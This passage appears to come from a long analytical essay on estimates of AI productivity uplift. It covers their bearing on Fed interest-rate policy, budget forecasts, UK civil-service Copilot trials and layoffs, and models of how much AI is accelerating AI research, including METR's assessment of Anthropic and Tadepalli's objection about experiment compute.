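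AI companies' demand for memory chips affects consumer prices. These companies buy a type of memory that takes up much of the industry's supply of silicon wafers, which leaves less for ordinary devices. Levin reports that prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7% in a year. Rugaber reports that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record, and that AI has also raised demand for electricity and copper.

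Even when the productivity gains arrive, inflation may not ease by the same amount. If wages rise by 4% a year and output per hour by 2%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2%. If AI lifts productivity growth to 3%, that increase falls to about 1%, but only if wage growth stays at 4%. If workers win rises of 5%, unit labour costs grow as fast as before, and if firms keep the saving as profit, prices don't fall either. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, made the objection more simply when she said, as Levin quotes, that AI has a clear effect on prices but an unclear one on productivity.

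Even if AI lowers inflation, interest rates may not fall. Jefferson pointed out that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more, which increases their demand for funding and raises interest rates. Households that expect higher incomes may also save less. Economists describe these effects as a rise in the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If AI raises the neutral rate, the Fed would have to set a higher rate to have the same effect on inflation. There may already be a small sign of this. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list heavy borrowing to pay for AI infrastructure among the reasons market commentators gave for higher yields on government debt.

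Warsh's supporters reasonably reply that caution can also do harm. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* argues that if the Fed underestimates what the economy can produce, high rates will hold back the investment that is expanding its capacity. This is a reason to measure capacity well, but as Warsh said at Jackson Hole, policymakers see only activity and have to infer supply.

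### How much AI could matter to the rate

A standard rule of thumb, the Taylor rule, gives a sense of the sizes involved. Warsh doesn't think the Fed can rely on any simple rule of this kind, and nothing below is a forecast of what it will do. In its original form the rule is

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5y$$

where $i$ is the Fed's rate, $r^*$ is the neutral rate after inflation, $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain.

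Suppose AI raises the economy's capacity by 0.5% in a year, roughly the top of the range implied by the inputs in the previous section, and demand doesn't respond at all. Then $y$ falls by 0.5 and the rule's recommended rate falls by 0.25 points, the size of one ordinary cut. Above-target inflation currently has nearly eight times as large an effect. Excluding food and energy, inflation was 3.3% in October 2026, 1.3 points above the Fed's target, so the rule adds 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95 points to the rate.

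If people expect the extra half-point of growth to last, and $r^*$ also rises by half a point, the rule calls for a rate 0.25 points *higher* than it would be without AI. If demand never caught up with supply over three years, the gap would widen to 1.5%, and the rule would again call for a rate 0.25 points lower. Warsh's conclusion therefore depends less on how productive AI makes people than on how long demand lags behind supply, which uplift studies don't measure.

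### The November conference

The Fed held a conference on AI, productivity and jobs at its San Francisco branch on 16 November 2026. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) page, the conference was meant to inform a task force that Warsh had set up to study the economic effects of new technologies. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists the task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic.

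Warsh opened with three scenarios, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes as illustrations, not forecasts. In the best, growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays near full employment. In another, growth is also high, but automation raises unemployment. In the last, the expected returns on AI investment fall, share prices drop and the economy slows. Rugaber notes that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many at the Fed blamed data centres for worsening it.

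The most striking productivity evidence came from company executives. Brown (2026), in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*, reports three examples:

- Max Levchin, who runs the lender Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. These may be the same claim stated twice, since engineers who work five times as fast need 80% less time per feature. As a cost figure, it would also have to include the price of the AI.
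- Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year. This could be a sign that AI makes it easier to start a company, but it doesn't measure how much those companies produce.
- Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said tools that transcribe appointments were saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. That is a large saving, but it is for "some" physicians, and the average could be much smaller.

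None of these compares people using AI with similar people working without it. They are useful evidence about what is possible in well-placed firms, but a central bank needs the average across the economy, including the firms that weren't invited.

Andreessen told the conference that both optimists and pessimists about AI would be disappointed by its economic impact, because large sectors such as health care, education and housing are slow to change. If he is right, productivity growth "may not grow very much", and the first step in the case for lower rates fails. His argument doesn't fit well with Ethansharris's earlier complaint that the task force did not need to meet because its leaders were "true believers" whose conclusion was already known. Jones was in the audience but did not speak, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

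### What the Fed decided

So far, claims about AI productivity have not led the Fed to cut rates. In September 2026 it raised them by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75–4%, its first increase in three years. The vote was unanimous and included Chairman Warsh. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, described productivity growth as strong but said the Fed raised rates because inflation was too high and had been for too long. The median projection of the Fed's policymakers put the rate at 4.1% at the end of both 2026 and 2027. Warsh did not submit a projection.

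The Fed left rates unchanged in October. Two members dissented in favour of an immediate increase, and almost all participants thought further increases would probably be necessary, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Reserve Minutes Reveal Broad Support for Further Rate Hikes* (2026). In the week before the November conference, many of Warsh's colleagues signalled support for further increases. President Trump was calling for cuts, but by 7 December another quarter-point increase at that week's meeting was nearly certain, according to ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026).

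Warsh had also said at Jackson Hole that the task forces' recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions. The recommendations are due by the end of the year, though some may be late. The productivity argument may therefore matter more in 2027, particularly if inflation falls for other reasons and policymakers have to decide how far to cut rates.

Levin also suggests that if AI investment stalls, someone who believes AI will bring down inflation in the long run might overreact and give up on further rate rises. Yet in the short run, a slowdown could reduce inflation by freeing up memory chips. The belief could then lead to the wrong policy even if it eventually proved correct.

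### Budget forecasts

Official budget forecasters have to make an assumption about AI's effect on productivity, because they need a productivity figure to estimate tax revenue. In its February 2026 outlook, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which would make total factor productivity about 1% higher by 2036 than it would be without AI. The assumed gain is a little above Acemoglu's estimate and about a tenth of Anthropic's first one.

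By CBO's rules of thumb, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth alters federal borrowing over a decade by several hundred billion dollars. If CBO had used Anthropic's figure, its projected deficits would have been far smaller, and Congress would have appeared to have room for tax cuts or spending that depended on a productivity gain nobody had yet observed.

Jefferson's point about interest rates applies here too. CBO's rules of thumb imply that a 0.1-point rise in interest rates increases government borrowing by roughly as much as a 0.1-point rise in productivity growth reduces it, because the government has so much debt to refinance. If AI raised both by the same amount, much of the benefit to the budget would disappear. A forecaster who adds the growth but leaves rates unchanged will overstate AI's benefit to the public finances.

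In November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) cut its medium-term forecast for underlying annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, even though the new figure included a boost from AI. The OBR assumed this boost would grow to about 0.2 percentage points a year by the end of its five-year forecast.

The OBR estimated that the 0.3-point cut would reduce tax receipts by about £16 billion in 2029–30. Over five years, a cut of that size each year lowers productivity by 1.5% in total. If AI's contribution rises in equal steps to 0.2 points over the same period, it adds 0.6% in total, which by proportion is worth roughly £6 billion a year in revenue. The Chancellor had left a margin of about £22 billion for meeting the government's main borrowing rule, so more than a quarter of that margin would depend on AI.

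Including a modest AI effect in a forecast is better than leaving it out, because leaving it out assumes the effect is zero. The central estimate may be too high or too low, but a government can revise its taxes and spending at the next budget. The risk is greater when a government makes a permanent commitment, such as a tax cut, based on a productivity gain that may not happen.

### Buying AI for the civil service

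The UK government ran two evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office software, at about the same time. Their headline findings were very different.

The larger was a cross-government trial between October and December 2024, in which about 20,000 civil servants had access to Copilot. In June 2025 the Government Digital Service reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which ministers described as nearly two weeks a year for each person. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which gives a speed multiple of 1.06 if none of the saved time is lost.

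The 26-minute figure comes from staff's own estimates of how much time they had saved. There was no control group, and nobody timed their work. METR's first trial showed that people can believe AI has saved them a fifth of their time when it has slowed them down. The survey also found that 82% of users didn't want to give Copilot up, which is good evidence that they liked it but doesn't show how much time it saved.

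The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot of 1,000 Copilot licences, which ran over the same three months, mostly with volunteers. Its analysts used a diary study, interviews, usage data and observations of some staff carrying out set tasks. Their August 2025 report found time savings on written work, such as summarising meetings and drafting emails. Users made presentations faster but to a lower standard, and their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. On average, people used Copilot only slightly more than once per working day, which makes a large daily saving hard to believe for the typical user in that department.

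The department did not find evidence that the time savings had led to higher productivity. However, measuring productivity wasn't one of the evaluation's main aims, and the analysts had collected little data on it. They had no count of the department's output with and without Copilot, and for much of its work, such as advising ministers on trade policy, it isn't obvious what to count. Newspapers went too far when they reported the result as a finding that Copilot didn't work.

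| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | About 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Main evidence | Staff estimates of time saved | Diaries, interviews, usage data and observed tasks |
| People working without AI for comparison | None | In a small number of observed tasks |
| Headline result | 26 minutes saved a day | No evidence of higher productivity |
| What it can support | Staff believed they saved time | Effects differed by task, with no verdict on output |

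The two results are therefore compatible. Staff may have saved some time on emails and summaries, overestimated how much, and used part of it in ways that didn't increase the department's output. A third evaluation, by the Department for Work and Pensions, compared staff who had licences with staff who didn't and estimated a saving of about 19 minutes a day. This design is better than surveying only users, but it still relied on survey answers, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

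Buying Copilot may still have been a sound decision. Its list price was about $30 per user per month. If an employee costs $40 an hour, the licence pays for itself by saving 45 minutes a month, or about two minutes a day. So the purchase might make sense even if the 26-minute figure is more than ten times too high. But this holds only if the department puts the saved minutes to good use and if finding and fixing errors takes no more than two minutes a day. A buyer would learn more from checking those two conditions than from a more precise estimate of the time saved.

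The government agreed terms with Microsoft for public bodies' purchases before it had any of these results. The five-year agreement, which covered Copilot and other Microsoft products, took effect on 1 November 2024, one month into the cross-government trial. It did not oblige public bodies to buy Copilot, so the evaluations could still influence how many licences each department bought. Both pilots tested Copilot as it was in late 2024, so a department deciding today would need to repeat the tests with the current version.

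### Staffing

Employers use uplift estimates for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as layoffs. An estimate that is too high can leave a company with too few people. Suppose a firm with 100 support agents believes that AI makes them 1.5 times as productive, and keeps only the 67 it thinks it needs. If the true multiple is 1.2, the firm needs about 83 agents. The 67 it kept can do only as much as 80 could without AI, so a fifth of the work doesn't get done.

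In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that its assessment had been wrong. Unusually, the employees could check the claim themselves because they saw how many calls were coming in.

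In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The chats an assistant can finish are likely to be the easier ones. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the assistant. The two-thirds figure may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to how many people Klarna needed.

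A company may also cite AI when it has other reasons to cut jobs. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would probably shrink its corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, many people assumed AI was the cause. Jassy then said the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for now, and blamed excess layers of management. Researchers who count announcements that mention AI will therefore include some jobs that companies would have cut anyway, and investors may reward a company for presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a technological success.

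Even an accurate uplift figure doesn't determine how many people to employ. If Affirm's engineers really are five times as productive, the company could maintain its output with a fifth of them. It could also keep them all and build five times as many features, or hire more because each engineer is now worth more. The choice depends on how much useful work remains to be done and on bottlenecks elsewhere. At the software company that set out to double its engineers' output, for example, the extra code put more pressure on reviewers.

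When the evidence is uncertain, an employer can reduce its risk by not replacing people who leave and checking whether response times and error rates get worse. This is slower than making people redundant, but it lets the employer test the productivity estimate along the way. Existing staff also keep their jobs, though people looking for their first job will find it harder to get one.

### Productivity forecasts as an argument against regulation

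If AI will add a great deal to economic growth, rules that slow it down will be very expensive, so high forecasts support an argument against regulation. At the Fed conference, Andreessen argued for a similar conclusion from a low forecast, saying that AI may do little for growth because regulation and limited competition protect large parts of the economy from change. Both high and low estimates can support the case for fewer rules, which suggests that the case depends little on the estimate itself.

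Andreessen's point has some merit. If a hospital isn't allowed to let AI make a decision, a doctor still has to spend time making it, however good the AI is. Health care, education and housing make up a large share of household spending, so slow progress in those sectors would hold down growth in the whole economy.

But Wexler gave the same conference an example of doctors saving hours a day under existing rules. The barriers also have little in common. Scrapping safety requirements for AI developers would not change the laws on who may practise medicine or the limits on house building. Someone arguing against a particular rule on productivity grounds needs an estimate of how much of the productivity gain that rule would prevent. A forecast of AI's total effect is the wrong figure because most of the gain would probably happen with the rule in place.

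Suppose AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth and a safety rule delayed every use of it by six months. Output would then be about 0.25% lower than without the rule for as long as the delay persisted, a cost of around $75 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. This is an extreme case, since few rules delay every use of AI. A government could compare that cost with the harm the rule is likely to prevent, which it couldn't do with a claim that AI will be worth trillions.

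GDP leaves out much of the harm AI can cause. Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" discusses new tasks that may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Companies make money from this work and it adds to measured output, even though it makes people worse off. A rule that stopped it would look like a loss in a productivity forecast. GDP can also understate AI's benefits, because it doesn't capture the full value of a better medical diagnosis or a free tutor.

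### A result that spread before anyone checked it

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large US company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists in a random order. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that their work led to 17% more new product prototypes. The best scientists reportedly almost doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

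People wanted this evidence because there was almost no experimental data on whether AI speeds up invention. The paper seemed to have a large sample, random assignment and real output measured over a long period. Two leading MIT economists, Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly, and the press covered it widely. Other researchers began citing it, although no journal had accepted it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science took questions about the study to Acemoglu and Autor. The two economists couldn't resolve the questions and alerted MIT, which reviewed the study confidentially. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint site that hosted it and from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.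 Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing discussions of AI and science.

The usual checks of method, sample size and confidence intervals would not have shown readers whether the experiment had taken place as described. The paper didn't name the company, which is common in research with confidential business data, so outsiders couldn't ask it. Someone with access to the original records or a contact at the company could have checked the basic facts before the results spread. MIT cited student privacy and did not say publicly what it had found, so people who had relied on the paper could not tell which results, if any, they could still use.

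## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

The productivity of an AI company's staff only partly determines how fast its AI improves, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers' work and computing power each limit how useful the other is. If everyone at a laboratory sets up experiments four times as fast but the laboratory has no more chips, most of the extra experiments have to wait. Staff can use the time they save to design smaller experiments or choose better ones, so research still speeds up, but by less than four times.

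### Greenblatt's formula

In the Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's 4x survey answer, Greenblatt offers a rough formula for the speed of research:

$$R = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is serial labour acceleration and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments, both as multiples of what they would otherwise be. The exponents sum to 1, so doubling both $L$ and $C$ doubles the speed of research. Doubling only $L$ makes research 1.46 times as fast.

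Companies also improve their models by using more computing power in the final training run, which doesn't depend on how fast their researchers work. Greenblatt credits about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, so the overall pace of progress is

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}R + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With four times the labour and no extra computing power, $R$ is $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.15, and $P$ is about 1.75. For AI progress to double, $R$ has to reach 2.5, which takes a labour acceleration of $2.5^{1/0.55}$, or about 5.3x. Greenblatt's April 2026 guess of a 1.55x labour acceleration implies that AI progress was only 18% faster.

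Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labour | Progress with 4x labour | Labour needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The right-hand column varies far more than the middle one. A company can tolerate this uncertainty if it wants to know roughly how much faster it is going, but not if it wants to know how much uplift it can have before progress doubles, because that could be 4x or 21x.

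In this formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, so there is no ceiling on research speed. If labour were harder to substitute for computing power, with an elasticity of 0.5, research could never go more than 2.2 times (1/0.45) as fast without more chips. Overall progress could then never exceed 1.8x, however large the uplift. Greenblatt thinks the formula without a ceiling is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about 30x.

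History gives some support to this view, since the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. But this evidence is weaker if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those experiments get more expensive as the runs grow, so the number a laboratory can afford has changed much less.

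### How much uplift would double progress

Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling range from 3.5x to about 40x. Kwa guesses about 3.5x, and Greenblatt's research formula gives the same figure if it excludes the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. As Greenblatt understands it, the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, would require about 8x. Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that uplift would have to rise about tenfold, which implies about 40x.

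We can compare these estimates by keeping Greenblatt's split between research and training and working out what exponent on labour would produce each estimate.

| Estimate | Labour needed for 2x progress | Exponent that would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5x | 0.73 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project | 8x | 0.44 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40x | 0.25 |

Kwa's exponent is just above the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt finds plausible. Anthropic's exponent is below that range, and its 40x figure is nearly twice the 21x that an exponent of 0.3 would require. If 40x meant that staff did everything 40 times as fast, it would imply that extra labour would add very little without extra chips.

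But the 40x is ten times a survey answer, so it may be a speed-up on current work instead. For the researcher in the earlier example, who spent half the day coding before AI, a 40x speed-up on current work would be a value uplift of $\sqrt{2 \times 40 - 1}$, or 8.9x, which is close to the AI Futures Project's 8x. Anthropic may therefore have had a fairly ordinary view of how research works but expressed it in an unusual unit.

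### Forecasting from uplift

The AI Futures Project also uses uplift to forecast when AI will take over coding. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In its simplest model, the part of coding uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

$$U(t) - 1 = (U_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

$U_0$ is uplift today and $d$ is the doubling time in months. The model subtracts 1 because a multiple of 1 means AI gives no help. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated present coding uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

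The forecast is sensitive to both present uplift and how fast it grows. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04x from METR's second trial as something like a lower bound on present uplift. Starting from 1.04x, the same growth would take 44 months.

The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That implies the gain doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerated the gain by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. But the two surveys aren't very comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later poll.

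The project's full model allows for changes in the growth of staff and computing power. It can also estimate the date from trends in revenue or in the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods give similar answers, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging, although they chose the inputs to all three.

An Automated Coder might still not double the pace of AI progress. If AI made coding 20 times as fast and helped with nothing else, the researcher in the earlier example would be $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, AI progress would then be 1.85 times as fast. Doubling it would require more computing power, or AI that also helps to choose and interpret experiments.

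### Measuring progress directly

All these calculations apply a formula with uncertain exponents to an unreliable estimate of uplift. An evaluator can avoid both by measuring how quickly a company's models are improving. That requires a single scale for comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026, which is hard to build because the tests that challenged the older model are too easy for the newer one.

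The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. In the standard version of the method, a model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores if other models link their tests.

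Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

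METR used this index in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. During the assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

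METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the last year's progress.

METR's overall estimate was about 2x, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the index's interval because it also allows for the index being a poor measure. METR limited the claim to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. Progress on messier work could be slower, and the index would not show the difference.

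### How firm the 1.9 is

Under other reasonable choices of data and method, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end, Anthropic had barely accelerated.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the pooled figure would be the less reliable estimate. An estimate of 1.4 still supports the conclusion that progress has probably sped up, but it gives much less reason to believe that progress has doubled.

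The choice of trend line also matters, because a single jump can look like a faster trend. Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models, perhaps partly because it was much larger. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026, gives an unusually large increase in training computing power as one of the likelier explanations. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one big training run adds another 7, it gains 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, but it could return to 15 the year after.

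METR had scores for unreleased models, which make a single jump less plausible. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could show a step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's headline figure.

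Two straight lines also can't show whether progress has settled at a new speed or is still speeding up. When Epoch AI tested public models for acceleration, it compared straight and broken lines with several curves, including a power law and an exponential. Whether progress is still speeding up hardly affects an estimate for the past year, but it matters a lot for a forecast. The data include so few models since October 2025 that they can't distinguish well between a steady new speed and continued acceleration.

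Any ratio of slopes is also valid only if a one-point gain at the top of the index represents as much progress as one at the bottom, which the statistical method doesn't guarantee. If a small real improvement now moves models a long way up the scale, the index will show an acceleration that hasn't happened.

METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't tell how far it makes up for these weaknesses. METR's prior expectations count in its favour, because it is harder to accuse people of looking for a result they didn't expect. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

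### How much of the acceleration AI caused

AI progress can speed up without help from AI. Todd notes that Epoch AI's public index already showed a faster trend from early 2024, when AI could do very little research. A slope of 1.9 is therefore not evidence of what caused the speedup.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from 1x to 2x, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, raising the pace to 1.8x. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

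Inverting Greenblatt's formula shows how much uplift that would require. For $P$ to be 1.8, research must go 2.2 times as fast. If AI did this purely by speeding up staff, it would have to accelerate their labour by a factor of $2.2^{1/0.55}$, or about 4.2.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a higher number. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra estimates that research would have to go perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power matter equally, the corresponding labour acceleration is the square of that, or 4x to 9x.

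Cotra then adds an effect that Greenblatt deliberately left out of the formula. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Suppose a laboratory has to triple its research effort every year to keep its old pace, and growth in staff and chips supplies this increase. At twice the pace, it gets through two years' worth of easy ideas in a year, so its effort has to grow ninefold. If staff and chips still grow only threefold, AI has to supply another factor of three every year. An uplift that doubles progress at first will therefore later be too small to sustain that pace. For this reason, Cotra puts the uplift needed today at about 10x, while stressing that this is very uncertain, and notes that it fits informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic staff.

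These reports are weak support because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Both 4.2x and 10x are also well above most earlier estimates of uplift. According to the AI Futures Project, a private estimate by Greenblatt was 1.7x, and METR's 2026 survey found a value uplift of 1.4x to 2x. Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap is large enough that something else may also have contributed.

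### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli thinks the missing contribution is computing power for experiments. METR ruled out growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not growth in computing power for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips to run those experiments.

Greenblatt's formula shows how strong. A company should keep adding chips until the extra research from one more is worth only what the chip costs. In the formula, the extra research from one more chip is proportional to

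$$\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

If AI doubles $L$, each extra chip becomes 1.46 times as valuable. If the price per chip stays the same no matter how many the company uses, the company should add chips until $L/C$ returns to its original value, which requires doubling $C$ too. $C$ therefore grows in proportion to $L$.

Research then speeds up by the full amount of the uplift. Based on the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and computing power for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to extra research computing power, leaving 20% unexplained.

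The required uplift is also smaller if computing power has kept up with labour. For research to go 2.2 times as fast, staff would then need to be only 2.2 times as fast, compared with 4.2 times if they had no extra chips. The lower figure is much easier to reconcile with the earlier estimates, which is probably the best reason to take the objection seriously.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides evidence about which figure is closer. It describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

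If that gain held for all research, an overall uplift of 4.2x would mean that Opus 4.6 already made people 2.3 times as fast as without AI. An overall uplift of 2.2x would require only 1.2x from Opus 4.6. Todd reports that Anthropic researchers told their employer in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median. If the researchers were right, this favours METR's account. METR's second trial found 1.04x and 1.22x, which favours Tadepalli's account, but it mostly tested slightly older models and probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. The comparison is only suggestive, because the pilot covered a single task with a measurable goal and Anthropic's staff have stronger models than Fable 5.

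Tadepalli's 55–45 split assumes that the price of chips stays constant, which is probably wrong. A company that wants more chips for research has to buy them in a tight market, or take them from training or from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli accepts this weakness but thinks the cost of chips would have to rise extremely steeply to support METR's figure. For AI to get 80% of the credit, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research computing power.

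Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research. By the same formula, AI's share reaches 80% if the company made less than a third of the best adjustment for it. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe a year into the acceleration, because dividing up computing power is one of the main decisions a frontier company makes. Barlark reports that a member of Anthropic's staff told METR that ideas and computing power had replaced code as the limits on their work. This suggests that extra chips would have been valuable, though it could equally mean that Anthropic hadn't given researchers enough of them.

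The exponents could be wrong too. If labour's exponent were much higher than 0.55, AI would account for more of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the evidence suggests a lower exponent, since Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research computing power. Under a formula like Greenblatt's, a company that spends efficiently divides its money in proportion to the exponents, so labour's would be below 0.5. At 0.45, AI's share of the acceleration falls to 36%, and the uplift needed to double progress without extra chips rises from 5.3x to 7.7x.

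METR does not appear to have replied publicly. Tadepalli charitably suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra research computing power because the chips were worth adding only once AI had made researchers faster. If so, both sides could agree on every fact and still give different percentages.

That is because "how much did AI cause?" has several reasonable meanings. In Tadepalli's case, 2.2 times the labour and 2.2 times the research computing power raise the overall pace to 1.8x, an 80% increase. If Anthropic wouldn't have added the extra chips without AI, AI accounts for the full 80%, which is METR's figure. If Anthropic had lost the AI but kept the chips, the pace would have been 1.28x, so AI accounts for 52 percentage points of the increase. If it had gained the AI but no extra chips, the pace would have been 1.36x, so AI accounts for 36 points. Tadepalli's 44%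 lies between these last two figures.

The full 80% is the right figure for judging whether AI development has started to speed itself up, since the AI set off the whole increase, but not for choosing what to restrict. In Cotra's reading, the test in Anthropic's safety policy is whether a doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Computing power that a company added because of AI doesn't fit clearly into either category.

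### Which limits would slow progress

Tadepalli concludes that the objection strengthens the case for rules that restrict research computing power. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to four possible policies. In the middle column, AI has made staff 4.2 times as fast and research computing power has stayed on its old trend. In the right-hand column, staff speed and research computing power are both 2.2 times what they would have been.

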